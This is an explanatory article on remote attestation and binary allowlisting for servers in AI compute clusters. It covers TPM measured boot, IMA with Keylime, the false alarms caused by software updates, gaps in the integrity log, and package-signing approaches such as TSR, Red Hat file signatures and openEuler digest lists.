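# Binary allowlisting and remote attestation for software in AI compute clusters

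## How a machine proves which software it runs

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer sends another party signed evidence about its hardware and software, so that the other party can decide whether to rely on the computer. Binary allowlisting, called whitelisting in older texts, is the practice of accepting only software whose exact identity appears on an approved list, and rejecting or flagging the rest. Attestation produces a record of what a machine has loaded that the machine's own software cannot easily fake, and this record can be checked against the list.

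Operators of AI clusters want both because their machines hold model weights and user data worth stealing, and because customers now expect evidence of how a cloud provider treats their workloads. The awkward part is the list. GPU drivers, machine learning frameworks and the programs that serve models to users can change every week and exist in many valid builds, and each build has its own identity. A list that falls behind produces false alarms, meaning attestation failures on machines that run only legitimate software. These are expensive. As the Trusted Computing Group argued in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an AI supercomputer of hundreds of racks has almost no slack, and one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. (The group is the industry body behind the main standards in this field.)

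### The parties and the list

Suppose a company keeps the decryption key for a model's weights on a key server, and a GPU machine in a data centre requests it. Before the server releases the key, someone has to establish whether the machine is running only software that the company has approved.

To prove which software it runs, a machine first needs a way to identify that software exactly. It can use a digest, a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest from a file of any size. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different digest. An allowlist for binaries is usually a list of the digests of approved files. Its security depends on the hash function, because if an attacker can make a malicious file with the same digest as an approved one, the allowlist will accept it. Researchers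 have shown how to make two different files with the same digest under the older function SHA-1, but no one is known to have done this for SHA-256.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the vocabulary that most of the field now uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published it as RFC 9334. The attester, here the GPU machine, produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence under a policy and issues a result, and the relying party, here the key server, acts on that result. The verifier depends on two other roles, both typically filled by the manufacturer. A reference value provider supplies the approved values for comparison, and an endorser vouches that the attester's signing key is held in genuine hardware.

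One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company may run the verifier and relying party on the same server and write its own reference values, and then it trusts only the hardware maker. If the cloud provider writes the reference values and also runs the verifier, the customer learns only that the machine passed the provider's own check.

Birkholz and colleagues define reference values broadly enough that a policy may test whether a reported value equals a reference value, lies in a range, belongs to a set, or is consistent with another reported value. Engineers often call reference values "golden values" and picture only the equality test. A binary allowlist is the set-membership test. The test against other reported values becomes useful when a list has to describe software that must work in combination.

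### Measured boot

A compromised operating system would happily report the digests of a clean one, so the record of what has loaded must sit where the operating system cannot rewrite it. On most servers that place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that manufacturers now often build into the processor. A TPM has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the register with a new digest, by this rule:

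new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ digest)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The registers that record the boot reset to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

Measuring software means computing its digest and recording it before the software runs. In measured boot, each start-up stage measures the next before handing over control. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) traces this chain on an ordinary Linux machine. The UEFI firmware, which runs when the power comes on, hashes a small program called the shim and extends PCR 4. The shim hashes the boot loader, GRUB, and extends PCR 4 again. GRUB hashes the kernel's start-up arguments into PCR 8, and the initial file system and the kernel into PCR 9. In the paper's design, a script then hashes the system daemon and two security policies into PCR 11.

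Take a simplified chain of three items in one register, with D1, D2 and D3 as the digests of the boot loader, the kernel and the initial file system:

- P0 = 0
- P1 = H(P0 ‖ D1)
- P2 = H(P1 ‖ D2)
- P3 = H(P2 ‖ D3)

The register's final value depends on every item loaded and on the loading order. Real digests are unreadable, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new digest and keeps the last three digits. If the boot loader's digest is 412, the kernel's is 87 and the file system's is 655, the register moves from 0 to 412, then to 859 (412 × 31 + 87 = 12,859), then to 284. If a patch changes the kernel's digest to 88, the register ends at 315. If the original kernel and file system load in the opposite order, it ends at 324.

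Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, as they could the toy rule. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* explains that this stops anyone from removing a measurement. GRUB records a kernel's digest in PCR 9 before the kernel runs. A malicious kernel can then extend PCR 9 any number of times, but to hide its digest it would have to find an input that turns the current value into the one an innocent kernel would have produced.

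Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement in the chain, so a verifier must trust it. Thomas and colleagues exclude attacks on the firmware from their analysis for this reason. Later measurements go into several registers to make maintenance easier. By convention, the firmware's measurement goes into PCR 0 and the boot loader's into PCR 4, so an operator can replace the boot loader without changing the expected value for the firmware.

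### The quote, the nonce and the log

Once the machine is running, the verifier can question it. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, lay out the exchange for routers and switches, and servers use much the same one:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it with a list of the PCRs it wants.
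2. The TPM signs those PCR values together with the nonce. This signed structure is the quote. The private key that signs it never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns the quote and an event log, which lists each item that the machine measured and the digest it recorded.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. Then it replays the log: starting from zero, it applies the extend rule to each entry in turn and compares the outcome with the signed PCR values.
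5. If they agree, the verifier compares the individual digests in the log with its reference values.

The log needs no protection. It is stored in ordinary memory, where a compromised system can edit it, but the value computed from an edited log will not match the signed value. If any step fails, the verifier should not trust the machine.

The nonce prevents replay, in which a compromised machine submits an old quote from before its compromise. A matching nonce shows only that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier sent its request. The measurements in the quote may be months old, since a server measures its kernel once per boot. Birkholz and colleagues also point to an unavoidable race, because the machine's state can change immediately after the TPM signs.

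The verifier also needs to know which machine produced a quote. A compromised machine could pass the verifier's nonce to a healthy machine and return the healthy machine's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this with a manufacturer's certificate that ties the signing key to one device's serial number. They acknowledge that an attacker who moves a TPM into a counterfeit device may defeat the scheme, so the hardware still needs physical security.

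The verifier often does not need the log to check the early boot. Firmware, boot loader and kernel load once, in a fixed order, so a given set of versions leads to one predictable PCR value, and the verifier can compare the reported value with it directly. The log then mainly helps to identify which component caused a mismatch.

Once Linux is running, a kernel component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs open or execute them and extends PCR 10 with each hash. The order of these measurements differs from one boot to the next because programs start in parallel, users log in, and scheduled jobs run. Ten files can load in 3,628,800 orders, each producing a different final PCR value. No list could hold every possible value for thousands of files, so the verifier has to replay the log and judge each entry individually.

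According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, firmware and boot loader may add about 50 log entries, while a sensible IMA policy adds about 5,000 at boot and can reach 100,000 as the machine keeps running. The kernel keeps the IMA list in its own memory, so memory use grows with the list, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*. Because IMA only appends entries, a verifier can record where it stopped and check only the new ones. The kernel writes each entry to the log just before it extends the register, so the log may run slightly ahead of the quote. A well-built verifier replays the log until the values match and ignores the surplus entries, whereas a carelessly built one would raise a false alarm. Keylime, an open-source verifier for Linux servers, applies the same replay to the boot log before it compares the entries with a reference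 state, as Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* describes.

### Measuring, enforcing and attesting

Secure boot, measured boot and attestation serve different purposes, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A machine can have any of them without the others.

Measured boot records which software a machine loads but does not block any of it, so the machine will still start a kernel containing malware. Its PCR values will then differ from the expected ones.

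Enforcement happens on the machine. Under secure boot, the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and refuses to start it if the check fails. IMA appraisal does the same for files, denying access to any file whose signature or stored hash fails verification. Appraisal needs neither a TPM nor a verifier, as the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* notes, and it sends no report outside the machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* demonstrates appraisal with the standard network command `ip`. The command runs from its usual location, but the system refuses to run a copy in the temporary directory because the copy lacks the signature that the file system stored beside the original. A list of approved digests would have accepted the copy because its bytes are the same.

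Remote attestation sends the record to another party, but it doesn't stop anything by itself either. The Trusted Computing Group observes that security does not improve if a verifier files its results in a log that nobody reads. The relying party has to enforce the result by withholding something, such as a decryption key, a network connection or a place in the cluster.

Designers can also have the TPM do part of the checking. Thomas and colleagues store their signing key under a rule that lets the TPM use it only while PCRs 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold the approved values, so a machine that boots anything else cannot sign. A new kernel changes PCR 9, so in the simplest version of the scheme the operator has to retire the old key and issue a new one for the new configuration. Alternatively, designers can use a separately signed rule that the operator can replace without changing the key. This makes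 updates easier but requires more care over who signs what.

### The launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, and in the arrangement described so far, the provider's host software can read that machine's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the memory from the host, using a technology such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. When the VM starts, the processor computes a digest of its initial contents, called the launch measurement, and includes it in a signed report. The report can also carry a public key whose private half exists only inside the VM, so a customer who accepts the measurement can encrypt data that only that VM can decrypt. The measurement covers only what was in memory at launch. Software inside the VM must measure anything loaded later, such as a framework, a container or a set of weights, or else the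 initial image must contain code that accepts only approved additions. Data sent to a GPU also leaves the protected memory, but newer accelerators can encrypt that path and report on their own firmware, for which NVIDIA publishes reference values. A confidential VM protects only against the host, and Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside one is as open to rootkits and malicious inputs as Linux anywhere else.

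### One digest or many

An operator can identify the same software at levels of detail ranging from a line for each file, in the IMA log, to a single digest for a complete disk image. The boot process checks or measures this image once, and it stays read-only while the machine runs.

The image is far easier to verify than the log, because the verifier compares only one digest, which does not depend on the order in which files load. But correcting a typo in one configuration file changes the digest of the whole image, and a mismatch does not show which of ten thousand files caused it. Small updates are easier to handle with a log, because a patched library adds only one digest to the list. However, the verifier must then account for everything that happens on a general-purpose server, including a harmless script that an administrator wrote yesterday. Fedorkow and colleagues assume that a device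 arrives as one self-contained package from one manufacturer, who signs a file of reference values (a reference integrity manifest) and ships it with the software. The software on an AI server does not all come from one such supplier.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a cluster permits 4 versions of firmware, 6 of the GPU driver, 10 of the kernel, 12 of the machine learning framework and 20 of the serving program, and any version may run with any other. If each machine reports one composite digest over all five, the number of acceptable values is 4 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 20 = 57,600. If it reports the five digests separately, the list needs 4 + 6 + 10 + 12 + 20 = 52 entries. The gap widens with each change:

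| Event | Composite digest | Separate digests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 57,600 values | 52 entries |
| New release of the serving program | 2,880 more | 1 more |
| New firmware version | 14,400 more | 1 more |
| Withdrawal of one faulty kernel | 5,760 fewer | 1 fewer |

The list is easy to store, since 57,600 digests of 32 bytes take up less than two megabytes. If the composite is a PCR value, a script can calculate the whole list from the 52 component digests and the order of loading. For disk images, somebody has to build each image to learn its digest. In both cases, a mismatch leaves the operator to guess which component is wrong. Thomas and colleagues also criticize attestations that deliver one opaque value, because appraisal becomes unmanageable once people update components piecemeal.

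The number is that large only if any version may run with any other. An operator who releases three complete images a month adds three values, however many versions of each component exist. So a single digest suits an organisation that controls the whole stack and can refuse every other combination, while separate digests suit one that has to accept whatever different vendors and teams install.

Separate reporting loses information that a composite value can carry, namely which versions engineers tested together. The 52 entries admit all 57,600 combinations, including pairings of driver and framework that nobody ever ran. An attacker with some control over updates can therefore assemble the weakest permitted combination from old versions that the operator forgot to remove. The verifier can recover part of the lost information with rules across components, for instance by accepting a certain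 framework release only above a certain driver version. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this kind of check of one reported value against another. Vendors can also bundle the reference values for a complete release. Each rule must be maintained, though, and a rule that is too strict causes false alarms of its own.

### What a matching digest proves

A match proves that the bytes the machine loaded are the bytes on the list, provided that the hardware is genuine, the first measuring code measures correctly and the hash function is secure. It does not prove that the package is the right one for the job, which Fedorkow and colleagues leave to the owner to determine.

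A matching digest does not show that the code is free of bugs or that it behaves well. If someone discovers a flaw in an approved kernel, the kernel keeps passing until its digest is taken off the list. A serving program that copies every user's prompts to a third party will also pass if its digest is on the list. The Trusted Computing Group says a hash is meaningful only with something like an audit or the publication of the binary. It adds that the digest alone is worthless to the customer if a state compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. Evidence of where a binary came from, such as signed build records or a build that outsiders can reproduce, helps but is not enough, since source code can be malicious too.

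Attestation is also limited to what someone chose to measure. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Intel's SGX, which protects a small enclave inside a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Attestation covers the code in the enclave but not the application that calls it, so a tampered application can feed false inputs to a legitimate enclave and the enclave's attestation still passes.

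Finally, the digest describes software as it was when it was loaded. IMA hashes a file when a program first accesses it and, according to the IMA documentation, will not detect an attack that alters memory afterwards. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running server can therefore take it over while every line of its log stays correct.

Catching that requires checking memory again. Thomas and colleagues did so with a tool that rechecks the data structures of a running Linux kernel. They loaded a malicious kernel module, and the next check detected it. Each full attestation took about 5.5 seconds, nearly all of it for the kernel check, and repeating it every 15 seconds reduced their test application's throughput by 1.3 per cent. That overhead is small, but the tool relies on the kernel for its data, so a rootkit written with the tool in mind could feed it false data. Thomas and colleagues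 exclude such attackers from their threat model and recommend a version that inspects the kernel from a separate virtual machine.

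## Linux servers monitored with IMA and Keylime

Keylime is the best-documented attempt to keep a file-by-file allowlist for a general-purpose operating system. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory introduced it so that cloud customers could check the servers they rent, and it is now an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It repeatedly compares each server's boot log and IMA log with a policy for as long as the server runs. *PDRIMA* (2025) dates IMA to 2004, so Linux has been able to produce the IMA log for two decades, but keeping a correct list to compare it with has proved harder.

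### How Keylime judges a server

An agent on each monitored server collects the logs and requests quotes from the TPM. The registrar and verifier services run elsewhere. The registrar stores the TPMs' public keys, and the verifier holds a policy for each server and decides whether the server complies.

When an agent first starts, it sends the registrar two public keys: the endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer has certified, and the attestation key, which will sign the quotes. The registrar confirms that both belong to the same TPM. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the TPM is genuine but does not identify the server it is in, and the agent supplies its own identifier. By default, Keylime does not check which server has registered. Keylime's *Attestation Security* leaves that check to the operator, who can keep an inventory of keys and machines or use certificates from the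 server's maker that contain a serial number. It also warns that a rented virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM with no link to hardware, so the customer has to trust the cloud provider that it behaves correctly.

After registration, the verifier periodically repeats the usual exchange of nonce, quote and log with the agent. To check files, it requests PCR 10 and compares the entries in the IMA log with the policy. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) applied this exchange to confidential VMs with virtual TPMs. Keylime had to accept a suitable manufacturer certificate for the virtual TPM, but the rest of the protocol was unchanged.

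The allowlist for files is part of the runtime policy, a structured text file. The policy's main section lists file paths, each with one or more accepted digests, and another section contains patterns for paths that the verifier should ignore. Listing several digests for a path allows both the old and new versions of a program while an update spreads through a cluster.

A separate policy on the server determines what IMA measures. The version in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* covers programs that any user runs, files that a process maps into memory as executable code (mostly shared libraries), and kernel modules that root loads. If a file triggers one of these rules and the runtime policy neither lists nor excludes it, the server enters a failed state. The guide suggests testing this by writing a script that prints "hello world" and running it as root. In the sample output, the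 verifier accepts 781 log entries, finds one file missing from the allowlist, marks the server as failed and stops polling it.

This rule is strict for a machine on which people do varied work. If a researcher compiles a ten-line program and runs it from a home directory, the server will fail attestation, just as it would if someone ran a rootkit.

The consequences of a failed attestation depend on what the operator has connected to the verifier, which might be an alert, a scheduler or a service that releases disk keys. Keylime's threat model counts a false failure as a successful attack, just like a false pass, because other systems may act on the result and spread the damage. Training clusters are especially exposed because a large training job runs in step across many servers, so withdrawing one can halt the whole job.

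### From a bare-metal experiment to IBM's cloud

An early experiment showed that Keylime could be fast. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system for renting out whole physical servers in which customers can run the verifier themselves. A newly allocated server starts in an "airlock", a network that isolates it from other machines while Keylime checks its firmware and boot software. A server that passes joins the customer's network, and one that fails goes to a pool of rejected machines. Allocating and preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation added roughly a quarter to the preparation time.

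Once the server was in use, IMA and Keylime continued to check its files. Keylime detected a violation in under a second, and IMA had no noticeable effect on Linux kernel compile time. After a violation, the customer can revoke the server's network and disk keys, remove it from the network, or restart it in a known state. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 16 blade servers that had no hardware TPM. They used a software TPM and imitated the delays of a real chip, so the timings are partly simulated.

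The experiment also showed a division of labour between cloud provider and customer that still holds. The provider can measure its firmware once per server and publish the approved values, but only the customer knows which programs should run afterwards. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues therefore assumed that only customers with strong security needs would use continuous attestation, and that these customers would run their own verifier.

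The kernel compile is a single workload, and Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* warns that measuring large numbers of files may slow a system significantly. The slowdown depends largely on what the IMA policy covers, because IMA has to read a whole file to hash it. If the policy covers every file that root opens, and a server loads 140 gigabytes of model weights as root, hashing them at one gigabyte per second would take 140 seconds. Keylime's suggested policy avoids this delay because it doesn't cover weights, which are data that no process executes. However, the IMA log then contains no evidence of which weights the server loaded.

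Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM used Keylime in its commercial cloud to meet regulatory requirements such as FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. A server had to pass attestation before it could run any customer's workload. IBM kept checking servers during normal operation and removed those that failed from the pool available to customers. It planned to extend Keylime quickly to its entire cloud fleet. In its annual review, Keylime (2022) reported that IBM was still using the software in production, at a growing scale.

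The deployment that Peters and Almasi described covered only measured boot, with IMA file checks planned for later. This was a sensible order, since the boot list is short and changes only when IBM replaces one of a few components. The list is also useful without file checks, because secure boot accepts any boot loader with a valid signature, including an old one with a known flaw, and vendors cannot easily revoke a signing key without preventing many machines from starting. Attestation against a list of current boot loader digests can detect these old boot loaders. IBM's experience is therefore good evidence that remote attestation can work across a large fleet, but much weaker evidence about allowlists for individual files.

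### When a routine update looks like an intrusion

Almasi, an IBM researcher, later studied the harder, file-level task with Margie Ruffin, Chenkai Wang and three others. Their case study of Keylime, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, appeared at DSN, a conference on dependable systems, in June 2025 (dblp, *55th DSN 2025*, 2025). The team ran IMA and Keylime in a simulated deployment. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the main findings were that unexpected operating system updates caused legitimate systems to fail attestation and that five weaknesses allowed attackers to evade detection.

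Linux distributions publish fixes at any time, and many servers install them automatically. The next time someone runs an updated program, the verifier fails the server if the runtime policy still contains only the old digest. The log entry is the same as it would be if an intruder had replaced the program.

In a large cluster, even a short delay in updating the policy can cause many false attestation failures. Suppose 2,000 servers install an update evenly over eight hours, and the new policy reaches the verifier one hour after the first installation. By then 250 servers have the new version, and all those that have run it may have failed attestation. If this happened every week, the cluster could have as many as 13,000 false failures a year.

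Correcting the policy does not always restore a server, because nobody can remove an entry from the IMA log while the machine is running. For example, according to Keylime, a server whose log contains an invalid file signature must restart before it can pass attestation.

Old digests are also harder to withdraw because log entries remain until the server restarts. If a server ran the old version of a program on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, its log contains both. A verifier that resumes where it stopped does not recheck Monday's entry. But if the verifier starts again from the beginning after the operator has withdrawn the old digest, it will fail the server, even though the old version was allowed when it ran. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old digest until every server has restarted, but this continues to allow the old version, which may have a security hole.

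Keylime developers Sturmann and Peters (2025) wrote in *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* that attestation needed accessible policy generation, clearer results and methods for handling system updates before it would be feasible in practice.

### Generating the list from packages

The simplest way to make a runtime policy is to hash the files on a running server. The policy fits that server well, but it also approves any malware already there, and it goes out of date with the next update. The Keylime project recommends creating the policy on a secure machine, ideally one permanently disconnected from the internet. It offers its policy-creation scripts only as a starting point and encourages users to develop their own process.

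A newer tool, `keylime-policy`, can instead read a package repository, the store from which servers download their software. Keylime's manual describes options for local and remote repositories in RPM, the package format of Red Hat and related distributions. The tool adds the digests of the files in each package to the policy, which can take a long time, particularly if the repository lacks an extended file listing. The operator can also add digests from other sources, such as an existing allowlist, a complete file system or the small file system that Linux uses during start-up. The tool can sign the finished policy to make later tampering detectable.

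With a repository as its source, the policy can include an update before any server installs it. An operator who controls the repository can arrange the work in this order:

1. Copy the new packages into a local repository that the servers cannot yet use.
2. Generate the new digests and add them to the current policy.
3. Send the combined policy to the verifier.
4. Let the servers install the packages.
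5. Remove the old digests once all the servers have restarted.

This procedure removes the race between the update and the policy, provided that no server can fetch packages from anywhere else. It also delays every security fix until the digests are ready. If the generator breaks, the operator has to choose between leaving known flaws unpatched and accepting false alarms.

A policy built from a distribution's whole repository will cause few false alarms because it accepts everything the distributor ships, including compilers, network scanners and other tools an intruder could use. Restricting the policy to the packages a server needs makes a passed attestation more informative, but the operator has to update the selection whenever the server's job changes.

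AI servers commonly run software that never enters the distributor's repository, such as in-house programs, packages from Python's public index, and GPU driver modules that the server compiles for its own kernel. Many also use Ubuntu, which does not use RPM packages. An operator can handle these cases by building a complete system image, hashing its files, and installing that image on every server. The hashes do not cover executable code that a server later creates or downloads.

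### What exclusions give up

Operators can exclude files that nobody can list in advance, either through the IMA policy or through Keylime's exclusion list. An IMA policy can skip a whole file system, so the log has no entries for its files. Keylime's exclusion list applies later. IMA still measures the files, as Red Hat notes, but the verifier ignores any mismatch. An investigator can then look up their digests in the log after an incident.

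Keylime's suggested IMA policy skips several file systems. Some, such as `/proc`, contain information that the kernel generates, so measuring them adds little. The policy also skips temporary file systems held in memory and the overlay file systems that containers use. According to a comment in the policy file, operators "almost always want to ignore" overlay file systems. On an AI server, however, the machine learning framework and the serving program usually run in a container, so the server can pass every check without providing any evidence about the software that changes most often.

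Red Hat's instructions list directories that `keylime-policy` automatically leaves out when it builds a policy from a running system, including `/tmp`, `/var`, `/mnt` and `/snap`. Container software commonly stores its images under `/var`, and many clusters attach shared storage under `/mnt`. The resulting policy has no digests for programs in those directories, so the operator must either add them from another source or leave those programs unchecked.

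An exclusion is most dangerous where ordinary users or network services can write files, because the verifier will accept any program that appears there. Ruffin and colleagues raised this problem with the kernel developers. Operators can reduce the risk by excluding individual files instead of directories, or by configuring Linux to refuse to execute programs from an excluded directory. Neither is as convenient as excluding the whole directory, and the false alarms that prompted the exclusion may return.

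*PDRIMA* describes two earlier designs that divide the log and the PCRs so that IMA can distinguish between containers. In *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2025) built a version that lets a customer check one container and its dependencies without seeing information about other customers' containers. They report that verification stays fast regardless of the number of containers. Someone still has to supply the approved digests for each container, and the evidence still depends on the kernel that all the containers share.

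### Gaps in the log itself

A better allowlist cannot help if the log omits the relevant file. In February 2025, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois, who co-wrote the study, wrote to the Linux integrity mailing list about two problems that his team doubted anyone could fully solve outside the kernel.

IMA normally records a file only once between restarts. This saves time and keeps the log short, since a busy server may run the same program thousands of times a day. But the log then shows only which files have appeared since the last restart, not when each of them ran again. If IMA first records a file under a path that Keylime excludes, later use of the file under another path may add nothing to the log. If a server has run a vulnerable program and then updated it, a later return to the vulnerable version may also leave no new entry.

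Sasaki and colleagues say that dynamically generated policies mitigate the problems in the study. These policies reduce false alarms because the new digest reaches the verifier in time. They must help less with the gaps where the server never sends a digest, because even a verifier with a current policy then has nothing to compare.

The kernel developers replied that IMA does not guarantee where a file is stored. In their view, what matters is the contents that a process reads, because those could corrupt the process. Somebody had proposed protection for directories, but the work had stalled. The developers agreed that IMA needed a way to detect a return to outdated software but said they had no good solution yet. Making IMA measure files again after a set period had also been discussed, but nobody had submitted the code, and they invited the researchers to do so.

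In the meantime, an operator can limit the problem by restarting servers regularly, since a restart clears the log and makes IMA measure everything again. Operators of a web service can restart its servers a few at a time with little disruption, but a training job that occupies a whole cluster for weeks has to save its state and stop.

The other problem Wang describes is that an approved interpreter can run an unapproved script without causing attestation to fail. When a user runs a script directly, the kernel treats it as a program and IMA measures it. When the user instead passes the script as an argument to an interpreter, such as Python or a command shell, the kernel treats only the interpreter as a program, and the script is just a file the interpreter reads. The same code therefore produces different evidence depending on how someone starts it.

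IMA could measure every file a program reads, but Wang expected this to be unmanageable and unbearably slow. The allowlist would have to cover configuration files, documents and datasets as well as code, and many of those change constantly. *PDRIMA* mentions a more selective approach, USIM by Eckel and colleagues, which measures text files that IMA does not cover. Wang preferred to have interpreters report to IMA which files they were about to treat as code, since the kernel cannot easily distinguish these from other files.

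Kernel developers accepted a set of changes for Linux 6.14 that lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether it should execute a script. A related change makes IMA measure the script during this check, even if the user supplied the script as an argument. The developers of each interpreter still have to add the check. This matters particularly for AI servers, where much of the training and serving code is in Python. If a server's Python interpreter does not perform the check, the log can show the interpreter and the compiled libraries it loaded, but not the script that used them.

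## Signed packages in place of hand-kept hash lists

An operator who keeps a list of file digests has to learn about every update before the servers install it. The operator can avoid that work by trusting the packages' distributor, which signs the digest of each file with a private key. The server includes the signatures in its IMA log, and the verifier checks them with the matching public key. The key stays the same when a program is updated, so the verifier needs no new entry.

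Berger and colleagues proposed this in 2015. It requires that every measured file have a signature and that installing a package not change anything the distributor could not sign in advance. Linux distributions did not meet these conditions at the time.

### What an update changes besides its own files

A package contains files and sometimes an installation script, which runs with administrator rights and can alter the rest of the system. For example, a database package may create its own user account, which adds a line to `/etc/passwd` and related files. The contents of these files then depend on which packages the server has installed and in what order. If three packages each add one account, a server can end up with any of 16 versions of `/etc/passwd`, and with ten such packages the number of possible versions is almost ten million.

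Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, counted these scripts in the two main repositories of Alpine Linux, a small distribution. Of 11,581 packages, 97.6 per cent had no script, and 225 had scripts that would break attestation, mostly by creating users or groups.

Changes to configuration files, such as account files, cause false alarms only if IMA measures those files. Keylime's suggested policy avoids these alarms by leaving the files out. But an intruder can then edit a server's configuration to allow remote logins, and every program on the server will still match its digest.

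### A repository that rewrites packages

Ozga and colleagues built an intermediary, the trusted software repository (TSR), that makes the outcome of an installation predictable. It handles an update as follows:

1. TSR reads the package index from several mirrors, which are public copies of the distributor's repository, and accepts the version that a majority of them report.
2. It downloads the new packages, checks the distributor's signatures and unpacks the files.
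3. It rewrites the scripts. TSR has already searched the whole repository for every user and group that any package might create. Each rewritten script creates all of them, in one fixed order, so every server ends up with the same account files.
4. It signs each file in the package, as well as the account files it has predicted, and repacks everything.
5. The server installs the package from TSR as if from an ordinary mirror. IMA adds the signatures to its log, and the verifier accepts them because it has TSR's public key.

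The majority vote protects against outdated packages. A malicious mirror can't forge a package, but it can offer an old one with a valid signature and a known flaw. With nine mirrors, TSR tolerates four bad ones.

Anyone who obtained TSR's private key could sign malware, so TSR runs in an Intel SGX enclave and generates the key there. A cloud provider hosting TSR cannot read the key even with full control of the machine, although Ozga and colleagues leave side-channel attacks on the enclave out of their threat model. Each customer attests the enclave, uploads a policy listing the mirrors, package signers and initial accounts it accepts, and receives the public half of a signing key specific to that customer. The customer still has to know the correct digest of TSR, which changes only when TSR's code changes.

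TSR could handle 99.76 per cent of the packages. It refused 28, including several command shells and a webmail program whose script writes a random key into a configuration file. Ozga and colleagues think an operator should set up the shells at the start, not during an update. They also found two packages that created an account with an empty password and a working shell, and reported them to Alpine.

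The delays were small:

| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Download the whole repository for the first time | 17 minutes |
| Rewrite all packages | 13.6 minutes, against 9.5 outside SGX |
| Rewrite one package | 11 milliseconds (median), 30 seconds (slowest) |
| Install one update | 141 milliseconds on average, against 110 from an ordinary mirror |
| Compare nine mirrors on different continents | About 2.2 seconds |
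| Store the rewritten packages | 3,110 megabytes, against 3,000 |

After the first run, TSR only has to process packages that have changed. The figures may be less favourable on an AI server. Packages too large for the enclave's 128 megabytes of protected memory took almost twice as long to process inside the enclave as outside it, although newer processors allow much larger enclaves. A machine learning framework with its GPU libraries can be about as large as the whole Alpine repository. The prototype also supports only Alpine's package format, and distributions that use more installation scripts might not reach the same coverage.

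### File signatures in Red Hat's packages

Some distributors now sign the files themselves, which removes the need for an intermediary. Red Hat has signed every file in its packages since version 9 of its Linux distribution. Oracle's *Runtime integrity checks with IMA* describes the same practice for executable files in Oracle Linux 9. An update then reaches the verifier in four steps:

1. Red Hat builds the new package and includes a signature for each file.
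2. When a server installs the package, a plugin for the package manager stores each signature in an attribute attached to the file.
3. When someone runs the updated program, IMA records its digest, path and signature in the log.
4. The verifier finds no matching digest in its policy, checks the signature with Red Hat's public key and accepts the file.

The verifier can obtain the key from the server's log. At boot, the server loads Red Hat's key into the kernel, and IMA measures it. Keylime compares the key's hash with its policy and, if they match, uses the key to check file signatures. The policy then needs a hash of the key instead of a digest for every file.

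Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that after a kernel update, a server fails attestation against a boot policy generated from its earlier state. Operators who use file signatures therefore still have to update the short list of reference values for the boot process whenever the kernel changes.

Installation scripts also remain a problem. In July 2025, a developer recorded in the change log of Fedora (2025), the community distribution that Red Hat sponsors, that several files fail signature checks because they change after installation, including `/etc/group` and the configuration of the SSH server, which controls remote logins. TSR predicts the contents of account files and signs them, whereas Fedora's setup tool now removes any signature that fails. If IMA measures an unsigned file, Keylime requires the operator to list the file's hash or exclude the file from remote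 attestation.

Software that doesn't come from Red Hat needs another signer. Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* explains how to create a key and use it to sign every file in an in-house package. The kernel accepts the new key only if a key it already trusts has signed it, so an intruder with administrator rights can't simply add one. An AI company could sign its serving programs and locally compiled drivers this way, but it would then be relying on its own build system as well as on Red Hat.

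Signed packages work less well with containers. Oracle reports that stored signatures can break Podman, a tool that lets ordinary users run containers. Podman copies some files and checks that their attributes match, but only an administrator can write the signature attribute, so the check fails. Oracle's workaround is to install the affected programs without signatures and exclude them from the local signature check.

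### Digest lists in the openEuler kernel

openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started, signs one list per package instead of each file. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* describes how this works:

1. When openEuler builds a package, a script writes the digests of its programs, libraries and kernel modules to a digest list, and the distributor signs the list or the package information that contains its digest.
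2. When a server installs the package, the package tools load the list into the kernel, which measures it and records it in the log.
3. When someone runs a program, IMA looks up its digest in the lists it holds. It makes a log entry only if the digest is missing.
4. When the server upgrades the package, the tools load the new list and delete the old one.

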